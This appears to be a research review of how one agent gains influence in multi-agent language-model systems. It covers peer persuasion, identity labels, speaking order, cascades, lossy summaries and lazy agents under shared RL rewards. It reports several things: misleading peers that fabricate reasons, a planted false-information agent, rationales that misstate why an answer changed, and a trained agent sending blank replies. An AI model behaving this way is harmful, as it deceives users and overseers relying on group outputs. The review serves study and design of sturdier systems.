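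To measure the pull of a message, the team looked at the probabilities the model gave to each option at the moment of answering. If the agent's previous answer was X and a disagreeing peer's answer was Y, the "adoption margin" is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

The margin m is zero when the agent is equally likely to choose X or Y, and positive when it is more likely to choose Y, its peer's view. A message that raises m by 1 multiplies the odds of Y over X by e, or about 2.7.

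The team then showed the reading agent the whole message, only the line with the final answer, only the reasoning without that line, or nothing from its peers. On Qwen, compared with showing nothing, the answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of adoption over staying put by 1.8. The reasoning alone raised the margin by 1.31, multiplying the odds by 3.7, and the whole message raised it by 1.95, multiplying them by seven.

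By this measure, reasoning accounted for 69% of the two separate effects combined on Qwen (1.31/(0.59 + 1.31)) and 60% on Gemma. On questions about values, its share was 66% to 70% for all three models. These shares are approximate because reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports, even without the final line, and because the whole message had more effect than the two parts added together on Llama and less on Gemma.

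An agent can therefore gain influence by giving reasons, even bad ones. In Ko and colleagues' study, the misleading peers were allowed to make up their reasons.

### Why a written rationale is weak evidence

When an agent changes its answer in a debate, it usually writes an explanation, but the explanation may not show how the agent reached the new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the new answer was already set before the agent began writing the explanation.

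Researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer and returned to the point where it had read the messages but not started reasoning. They forced it to choose an option there and checked whether the choice matched its final answer. In debate, it matched in 65.4% of changes on Qwen, 52.4% on Llama and 48.5% on Gemma. In reflection, it matched in 22.3% on Qwen, 35.4% on Llama and 12.6% on Gemma. So in roughly half to two-thirds of the changes that followed a debate message, the agent's final answer could be recovered before it wrote any reasoning.

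Some of the gap between debate and reflection is expected, because a peer in a debate may have just written the new answer, and an agent forced to choose can copy it. An agent in reflection has no peer's message to copy.

The team also ran two checks on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced choice left the gap intact, so extra text alone does not explain it. Inserting reasoning about a different question shrank the gap from 43 points to under 5, mainly because the reflection figure rose to 48%. It isn't obvious why unrelated reasoning should have that effect, and the result makes the comparison with reflection harder to interpret. The match rate in debate still shows how often the agent was leaning towards its final answer before it started explaining it.

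In the remaining third to half of changes, the forced choice did not match, so the agent's own reasoning may have mattered. But a transcript looks the same in both cases, because an agent can cite the facts of a question to support an answer it took from a peer.

Some rationales may name what really influenced an agent's answer, but the wording alone can't show which ones do. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, a representative running on Qwen2.5 7B read responses from four correct peers and one misleading peer, which ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, and gave the misleading peer's answer. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's persuasiveness, but the rationale refers only to the text of the question, not to any other agent, and the representative might have made the same mistake alone. In another example, the agent explains in its rationale that most of the responses favoured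 the chosen answer.

This is a problem for studies that use agents' explanations to count who persuaded whom. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models discuss photographs of plants and counted how often an agent cited a peer's reasoning for changing its verdict. Qwen-VL credited GPT-4.1 with 882 of its changes, while GPT-4.1 credited Qwen-VL with 145. Qwen-VL also credited Grok-4.20 with 324 changes, although Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three and revised its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases.

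That looks like influence without matching competence. The revision rates are solid evidence because anyone can see from the record whether a verdict changed. Crediting each change to a particular agent is less certain because it depends on what the agents wrote.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) suggests that an agent can adopt another's answer without revising the fact that contradicts it. The paper examined agents that gave in to a scripted majority. When they stated the majority's answer, their internal states still represented the premise that had led to their original, correct answer. This doesn't prove that they still believed the premise, and the causal evidence covers only Qwen models.

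### Who the reader takes the sender to be

The same message can have more or less influence depending on how its sender is described. Batra and colleagues gave a reader one message from a disagreeing peer, described as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public. They also described the sender's track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. These descriptions were independent of the argument's quality.

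A peer's track record mattered more than its status in all three models. Replacing a poor record with a strong one multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary person multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

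The team checked whether the record had more effect than status only because it produced a larger change inside the model. They copied the internal signal for each description from one run into another and scaled the two signals to the same size. The record still had 3.7 times the effect of status on Qwen, 14.3 times on Llama and about 1.4 times on Gemma.

The effect of a title therefore varies widely between models. This may help explain why Zhu and colleagues saw a medical system side with an agent because of its "Radiology" label, even though Llama barely reacted to a professorship. The track record in this experiment was only a phrase in the prompt. Preferring agents with good records seems more sensible than deferring to titles, but a false record could give an agent the same advantage as a real one. A real record can also go out of date, as it did in Abedini and colleagues' experiments.

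*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that agents conformed more to a wrong consensus from members of their own group than to one from outsiders.

Agents can favor a response because it is labeled as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on an agent's previous response and a disagreeing peer's response without changing the text, so the peer's response appeared as the agent's own. Labeling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would give the same answer by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by at most about 3%. Some of an agent's apparent stubbornness may therefore come from how the system labels its earlier messages.

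### Hiding identities

If labels distort judgement, an obvious remedy is to remove them. The prediction-market panel described at the start already passes on its agents' reasoning anonymously. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured the effect of anonymity in debates between five copies of one model, where each agent reads one peer's response. The ordinary prompt labels each response as the agent's own or a peer's, while the anonymised prompt includes both responses without the labels.

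The team looked at rounds in which an agent and its peer disagreed. "Conformity" is the share of those cases in which the agent then gives the peer's previous answer, and "obstinacy" is the share in which it repeats its own. In the team's model of belief updating, the gap between them is

Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / A.

The two α terms are how strongly the agent already believed each answer, and the two w terms are the weight it gives to an answer because of its label. A is the agent's total belief weight after the update. Because all the agents are copies of one model, differences in belief should cancel out on average. Any remaining gap must then come from the labels, so removing them should bring Δ close to zero.

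Without labels, agents in many cases followed their peer about as often as they kept their own answer. On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B followed its peer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own answer in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, and the gap between the two rates fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

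The remedy did not always work as well. On the same medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from favouring its peer by 0.151 to favouring its own answer by 0.157. GPT-OSS-20B kept more than half its gap on school mathematics.

A balanced gap doesn't guarantee better answers, because an agent also needs to accept good corrections. Choi and colleagues measured how often an agent gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and how often it replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymity cut the harmful changes by 64.3% and the helpful ones by 14.9%. If the agents are copies of the same model, an agent should be right when its peer is wrong about as often as the reverse. Anonymity then raises accuracy if harmful changes were originally at least about a quarter (0.149/0.643) as frequent as helpful ones.

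Choi and colleagues found that labels mostly made agents favour their peers, but when Batra and colleagues swapped the labels, calling a text the agent's own made it more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B showed both patterns, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict. The two teams also used different prompts, and Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it wrote any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues counted its final answers. The same labels may therefore not have the same effect in another system.

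Removing an agent's earlier answer from its view, and not just the label showing who wrote it, could make the agent much easier to sway. In *Silent Dissent*, the agent on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its scripted peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden. A system might remove these answers for anonymity or to save space.

Anonymity is a disadvantage when one agent is better informed, since the others can no longer use its record to decide how far to trust it. It also does not change the content of messages. The peers in Ko and colleagues' experiments had no names, titles or stated records, yet a single peer could still lower the representative's accuracy by more than ten points by writing three paragraphs.

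## How do framing, speaking order and system layout favour one agent?

An agent can determine a group's decision without persuading the others. It may write the question they answer, speak before they have formed a view, summarise their replies, or leave an assumption in notes they read later. Its advantage then comes from its place in the system, so better arguments from the other agents may not help.

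Suppose a manager asks a multi-agent system whether the company should cut its customer-support budget. The orchestrator, here a planner, asks three workers responsible for staffing, software and customer relations, "How can we cut the support budget by 10%?" The staffing worker proposes closing the night shift, the software worker finds a cheaper ticketing system, and the customer-relations worker lists the services that customers use least. The planner combines these replies into a plan. All three workers did what the planner asked, and none considered leaving the budget alone.

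### The wording of the task

The workers could not notice the planner's mistake because they never saw the manager's question. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar layout, in which each worker starts with an empty context, reads only the subtask the orchestrator has written, and returns only its final answer. The study compared this layout with a single agent that searched the web itself. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked up publication years of books, ages of Nobel laureates, GDP growth rates and launch years of products. The same model played orchestrator and worker in each run, so neither had an advantage in ability.

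Delegation made little difference for facts that predated the models' training cutoffs. The single agent and the system that had to delegate both scored 77%. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75%, compared with 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 64% when it could choose whether to. The largest drop was in GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures, which fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate.

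Orchestrators often added details to the queries they delegated, and those details were frequently wrong when the facts were recent. One orchestrator needed the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but assumed it was a film and told the worker to look for a film. The worker is then answering a different question, however well it searches. Orchestrators also distrusted correct work. When a worker dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, one orchestrator dismissed the answer because it believed the year was 2022.

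The lost accuracy also reflects inefficient searches and failures that workers did not report, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Stojanovska and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the workers the same and change only "whether" to "how" in the planner's message.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs. In one of the systems, CaptainAgent, 20% of the failures began when the manager agent gave the group a wrong task. Because the paper counts only failures, this figure does not show how common such mistakes are overall.

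An orchestrator also chooses which worker to rely on and may have little reason to reconsider. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), orchestrators reassigned work only after they received evidence against their first choice. Even with four subagents, they received no such evidence in half of the tasks.

### The first draft

Now suppose the three workers speak in turn, and each reads everything said before. The staffing worker goes first and proposes closing the night shift. The software worker adds a chatbot to cover the nights, and the customer-relations worker drafts an announcement. Both later workers refine the first proposal without offering an alternative.

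*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured how much speaking order matters in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, so only the first speaker in the first round answered without reading another agent's response. The majority of their last answers became the team's answer. The study used ten pairs of models and 798 multiple-choice questions.

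To measure influence, the researchers first asked each model to answer alone. They then examined the questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed and the group ended with one of their two answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer in 79.8% of these cases when that model spoke first, and in 58.8% when it spoke last. Moving the stronger model from first to last therefore doubled the weaker side's share by order alone, from 20% to 41%, and lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 66.4%.

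Some of this may be majority pressure. When the stronger agent speaks last, it has just read messages from two weak agents, the second of which had already read the first's message. Xu and colleagues tested only these two speaking orders, always with two weak agents, so their results can't separate the influence of one first draft from that of two agents who agree.

Prompting the stronger agent to be less agreeable partly offset the disadvantage of speaking last, raising its influence to 68.4% and accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Also prompting the weaker agents to be more agreeable raised the stronger agent's influence further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell back by almost one percentage point. The weaker agents were sometimes right, and the group did worse when they yielded too easily.

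Other experiments suggest that the first speaker's advantage depends on the task. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. When a partisan agent spoke first in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents initially leaned towards its side. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. *CalBench* (2026) had agents negotiate meeting times, and the first speaker often shaped the negotiation by proposing slots. Yet first speakers' schedules were about as good as everyone else's, with a cost 1.84 above the best possible, compared with 1.86 for the other agents.

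Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which agents read a set of finished opinions together and were influenced more by those nearer the end. A designer therefore can't assume that the first position is always the strongest.

### How early choices start a cascade

Early agents can determine the outcome even if they give no reasons. Suppose many agents choose in turn between options A and B. Each has a private clue that points to the right option 60% of the time and can see all the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

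The first agent follows its clue and picks A. The second agent's clue also points to A, so it picks A too. If the third agent's clue points to B, it has one clue for B and can infer two for A, so its best choice is A. It would have picked A whatever its clue, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent and every agent after it face the same two-to-one evidence. This is an information cascade, which Abhijit Banerjee described in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

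If the second agent's clue contradicts the first agent's choice, the evidence is balanced. Assuming that the second agent then follows its own clue, the third agent starts afresh. A cascade begins as soon as one option is two clues ahead, and the probability that it settles on the wrong option is

0.4² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 31%.

Adding agents does not reduce this figure, because the first few clues decide the result and later agents add no information. This happens even though no agent in the cascade is persuasive or foolish. If 101 agents voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

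In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for cascades in large populations of language-model agents. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. In Music Lab, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and in those markets the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict.

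Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs, so that none could be in a model's training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. The agents took turns and never exchanged messages. On its turn, each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

The team ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all:

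- One independent world of 1,440 agents displayed no counts. Its results show how appealing each song is to that model.
- Eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents displayed the number of recommendations so far, with the titles in random order.
- Eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents also listed the songs from most to least recommended.

The main measure compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ:

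D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. The team first added half a recommendation to every song so that no share was zero. Every model diverged from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong.

Different songs also became hits in parallel worlds. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, a song's share varied between worlds more than twice as much as it did among people. Reasoning models were only slightly less predictable than people on average, and three were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

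To see how much the early agents mattered, the team compared song shares among the first 30 agents in each world with those among all later agents. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. "Appeal" correlates popularity in the influence worlds with popularity in the independent world, and "first 30" correlates early choices with later ones.

| Population | Appeal, weak | First 30, weak | Appeal, strong | First 30, strong |
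|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while appeal hardly predicted popularity at all (0.118). In 15 of 16 human markets, popularity matched appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. In the language-model worlds, the match improved in some and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

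Models that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less, and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one. Letting agents preview 12 songs instead of four also weakened the effect, though the main patterns remained. The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to the music, chose how many songs to try and saw a different screen layout.

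No single member of the early group captured these worlds, since the group had 30 members. In a panel of five agents voting in turn, the first one or two votes could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test small groups or mixed teams.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the customer-relations worker ends its reply by warning that customers who can't reach support at night often cancel. The planner condenses the three replies into "All workers identified savings." The summary is true, but the manager never learns that one worker had doubts. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of how agents communicate, describes layouts in which a summarising agent regularly merges the others' messages, and warns that this agent may misrepresent them.

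Facts can disappear even without an appointed summariser, because agents restate the discussion in every round. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. It divided the facts among agents assigned opposing positions and tracked which facts still appeared in their messages.

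Groups of GPT-4.1 agents that could all read one another lost 68% of the important facts about news issues after three rounds, compared with 19% when the same agents wrote three rounds without interacting. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 groups lost between 22% and 38%, depending on the topology and the type of issue. These figures may overstate the damage, because a fact counts as lost if an agent still took it into account but no longer mentioned it. But in a separate test, the group's final judgement was wrong 19% of the time on cases that a single model judged correctly with all the facts.

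When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, the group kept a wider range of positions but lost about as many facts as it did without that instruction. A summary may therefore record that one worker disagrees but omit the reason.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) examined what happens when agents summarise earlier summaries. In one set-up, a single agent played a small text-based game with hidden rules eight times and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents each played once and passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history was lost when agents relied on notes.

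Most of that loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Liu's agents held no competing opinions, and Wan and colleagues did not test a dedicated summariser. Their experiments show that condensing loses information, but not whether a summariser's own opinion determines what it keeps.

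### Facts that only one agent holds

The customer-relations worker's warning may never reach the planner. If all the workers received the same briefing on costs, they will probably discuss costs, and the worker with the cancellation figures may not realise that nobody else has them. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tests, in which shared facts favour a wrong option and members must pool the facts they hold individually to find the right one. Anthropic's experiment with groups of four agents follows the same pattern.

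Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the hill look like a bad choice. Each agent also holds a different fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading to the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire is blocking that truck. West City and East Town both look bad only when the agents combine these facts. North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open.

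Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the system made every agent disclose everything in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%. A "secretary" that summarised the discussion each round raised it only to 24%, because it could not include facts that no agent had mentioned. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the secretary raised accuracy from 17% to 71%.

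These groups failed without any dominant agent, so the results are not evidence of capture. But they suggest that an agent that writes the common briefing could have a large advantage, since discussion favours the facts it chooses to include. Li and colleagues did not vary who wrote the briefing.

### One assumption in every later prompt

After the discussion, the planner adds a line to the system's shared notes: "Support budget to be reduced." A month later, another group of agents plans staff holidays, and the system copies the notes into each agent's prompt. None of these agents took part in the discussion, and they plan for a smaller team because the notes present the cut as settled.

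*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that errors commonly spread when an agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In the median failure, there were five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Liu cites studies in which agents copied a wrong stored record into later tasks, and in which a stored conclusion influenced the observations that then seemed to confirm it.

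Wan and colleagues came closer to testing one agent's influence over a shared context. They gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group false information and an opposing position, while the others had true but partial facts. The false information appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs. When it entered the discussion early, the group ended up free of it only 12.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when given the complete news article, so the problem was the information each agent could see.

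In this discussion, agents could still object, and the false agent kept taking part. A stored note may be harder to challenge because its author is no longer there to question, but none of these experiments altered just one assumption in a shared memory and measured the effect on later decisions.

### Changing the layout

If every agent gives its opening answer before any exchange, neither a first draft nor a running count can influence those answers. In Hashemi and colleagues' independent worlds, where agents saw no counts, two random halves of the same population favoured almost the same songs. If agents must see counts, a designer can still avoid ranking the options by count, since ranking increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models.

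A fixed discussion procedure can bring out what each agent knows. Li and colleagues had agents spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Accuracy rose from 4% to 80% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Appointing a dissenter was less reliable. On a smaller set of tasks, one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

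Rotating the speaking order gives every agent the first turn equally often. This evens out influence over many decisions, but each decision still has a first speaker. Rotation can also reduce accuracy if one agent is clearly more capable, because Xu and colleagues' teams did best when the stronger model spoke first.

None of these measures would have corrected the planner, because three workers who answer separately or in rotation would still explain how to cut the budget. To correct the planner, the system needs to pass the manager's original request to every worker and let a worker object if its subtask doesn't match. *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends a similar check, in which the receiving agent asks a short question at the handoff before relying on another agent's result.

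Stojanovska and colleagues did not test passing the original request on to workers. They told workers to report failed searches, but this brought only limited gains. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that language models can struggle to use even complete messages, so a worker might read "whether" in the original request and still answer as if it said "how".

Wan and colleagues suggest that agents keep a shared ledger of evidence and caveats to preserve dissent, though they did not test one. In Liu's experiment, telling the note-writer to keep a structured ledger changed little, while access to the full record helped a great deal. The planner should therefore write its summary from the workers' original replies and quote the customer-relations worker's warning in full. But agents then have more to read, and designers often delegate work to keep each agent's context short.

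## How can training rewards leave one agent doing all the work?

Developers can train a team of agents with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The simplest reward depends only on whether the team's final answer is correct, and every agent receives it. An agent can therefore receive a reward for its partner's work. If a planner solves a problem alone and its partner replies with a blank line, training reinforces both messages.

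Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. A shared reward does this badly, but it doesn't by itself favour blank replies. If the planner always solves the problem alone, careful replies earn the reward just as often as blank ones, so on average training favours neither. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Subtracting what the team would have earned without an agent removes the credit for its partners' work but leaves that agent's average update unchanged, as long as the other agents stay fixed. A shared reward makes learning noisier, so an agent may be slow to become useful, but something else has to cause it to learn to do nothing.

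### Lazy agents before language models

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described how a shared reward can push one agent to stop contributing, and named this the "lazy agent" problem. In their example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player is the better scorer, the other player's shots lead to fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. The team scores more in the short run, but the weaker player can't get better at shooting because it no longer tries.

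Their remedy was to learn a separate estimate of future reward for each agent and train only the sum of the estimates on the team's reward:

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here Q is the team's expected future reward, hᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. In a maze game called Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when either delivered one. Each agent's estimate mostly came to track its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the agents were never told who had earned the points.

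Across seven tasks, this method did much better than training one controller for both agents or training each agent separately on the team's reward. But laziness was still a problem in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor when the agents had separate networks. Agents learned that task perfectly when they shared network weights and each received a label for its role.

### A planner with a silent partner

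Language-model agents can become lazy even when they share weights and have assigned roles. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in ReMA, a training method that another team had published earlier that year. In ReMA, a planning agent breaks a mathematics problem into steps and monitors progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two agents take turns and run on the same model with different prompts. The reward depends only on the final answer, and every turn in a run receives the same credit.

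In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. After training with Zhang and colleagues' own method, the planner asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoning agent found both pairs and calculated the correct answer, 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

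To measure laziness, the team blocked the model's attention to one agent's message, so that the next message could not draw on it directly. They then compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block, using the type of divergence that Hashemi and colleagues used for song shares. For example, a message that shifts the probabilities of two possible next words from 50/50 to 90/10 scores 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, while one that leaves them unchanged scores zero.

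Before training, both agents had substantial influence by this measure. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 75.0% for the untrained agents and 74.4% after ReMA training. A prompt that prohibited blank replies and told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoning agent raised accuracy to 75.6%. The prompt also narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent's influence remained below its original level. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 78.4% accuracy.

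The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is a difference of three problems, well within chance variation. Averaged over seven sets of problems, ReMA training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.2% to 52.0%. But training the same model as a single agent raised it to 55.1%, so the second agent brought no benefit. Zhang and colleagues' method averaged 58.4%.

The influence score measures only an agent's effect on the next message. A reasoning agent that checked the planner's calculation and confirmed it could also score low, because the planner might have continued the same way without the confirmation. The blank and copied replies in the transcripts are better evidence that the agent had stopped working.

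These results show that one agent took over the work. Zhang and colleagues hid messages but didn't change the claims in them, so the results don't establish that this agent's view determined the answers.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the step in ReMA's training algorithm that adjusts for the number of turns in a run. The algorithm generates a group of runs for each problem and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Runs that did better than average get a positive signal, and the others get a negative one. ReMA then divides each run's signal by its number of turns, so that a run doesn't count for more just because it has more turns.

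If Z is the raw signal from one turn and T is the number of turns in the run, the update from that turn is g = Z/T. For a short run S and a long run L that start in the same way and earn the same reward, the sizes of the updates compare as follows:

|g_S| / |g_L| = (T_L / T_S) × |Z_S| / |Z_L|

Suppose one run takes two turns and another takes five, and every turn has a raw signal of 1. Dividing by the number of turns gives each turn an update of 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/5 in the longer one, so a turn in the longer run needs 2.5 times the raw signal to produce an equal update. During the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than other runs. The team concludes that the division favours laziness.

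The formula compares only the size of the updates, so it applies equally to failures. If both runs fail and every raw signal is −1, a turn in the short run gets −1/2 and a turn in the long run gets −1/5. Zhang and colleagues claim that the shorter failure "is penalized less", but their formula implies a heavier penalty. The proof in the appendix deals only with magnitudes, so it doesn't support the claim. They also cite Dr. GRPO, which had earlier warned that dividing by the length of the text favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

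Larger rewards for short successes and larger penalties for short failures can cancel out. For example, in eight runs on one problem, the reasoning agent might send blank replies in four runs that last two turns each, and do real work in the other four, which last five turns each. If three runs of each type succeed, the average reward is 0.75, and after the usual scaling each success gets a signal of about +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The signals for each type of run add up to zero, and dividing them by the number of turns doesn't change that. If the blank replies succeeded less often than real work, their total would be negative, and dividing by two instead of five would discourage them more strongly.

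When the length of a run depends only on whether the agent works, the division affects how fast the agent learns but not which behaviour it learns. But it can favour laziness if length also depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose runs with blank replies end after two turns when the answer is right but continue to five when it is wrong. Their total is then 3 × 0.58/2 − 1.73/5 ≈ +0.52, while the total for real work is still zero. The paper's turn counts don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they can't show whether this happened.

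Only two parts of the argument hold up: equally successful short runs receive larger updates per turn, and lazy runs were shorter early in training. The division therefore plausibly contributes to laziness, but removing the division provides better evidence.

### Repairing the training signal

Zhang and colleagues dropped the division and added a reward for messages that influence the next one. Measuring influence from a single run is unreliable, so they grouped messages that expressed nearly the same idea in different runs and averaged their scores. The averaging is loosely modelled on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team.

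The reasoning agent can also restart, which means discarding its earlier replies and working again from the planner's instructions. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or an incorrect one less likely, and a penalty if it does the opposite.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model when the team left out one change at a time.

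| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division kept | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| No restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |

Leaving out the influence reward lowered accuracy the most, and keeping the division lowered it the second most. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points there is two problems, but the order is the same on the other three sets. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it can't show how much each change reduced laziness.

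With all three changes, both agents' influence grew during training, partly because the method rewards influence directly. An influential message can still be wrong. The method also had an advantage over ReMA because the team first trained the model on examples of restarting that GPT-4o had helped to write. Even without restarts, the method beat ReMA on all four sets using the other two changes.

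The published formula for influence is the next message's log-probability when the earlier message is hidden, minus its log-probability when the earlier message is visible. A message that makes the next one more likely would therefore lose reward, which is the opposite of what the text describes. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the method would need to check the code.

### Does laziness appear elsewhere?

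In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a similar pair, a "Thinker" that writes out its reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer. They credited the Thinker with the difference between the team's reward and what the Solver earned alone:

Δ = R_team − R_solver alone

Under the new credit rule, a Thinker that adds nothing gets no credit, even if the team succeeds. Training with a shared reward raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.4%, while training with the new rule instead raised it to 77.6%. The new rule beat shared rewards on MATH500 for all four models compared. On the 40 problems of AMC23, however, the same Qwen2.5 model scored 57.5% with shared rewards and 45.0% with the new rule. The study did not track either agent's influence during training, so a Thinker might still have become lazy without a visible drop in accuracy.

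In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All 36 combinations improved on their untrained versions, although every agent received the same reward. In one design, three voters answered separately and a fourth agent chose or combined their answers. After training, the voters were still less accurate than a model trained alone, even when each voter's reward depended on its own answer. The shared reward did not cause this gap, though it widened it late in training.

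A different averaging step favoured one agent over the others. When all the agents shared one set of weights, the algorithm averaged the training signal over the words in each message, so each word in a short message counted for more. In mathematics, the deciding agent wrote much less than the agents solving the problem, so its messages had an outsized effect on the shared weights and the solvers learned slowly. Reweighting by message length let a shared model learn almost as fast as separate models. Like the division by turns, this technical choice affects how much each role learns, whether or not anyone intended it.

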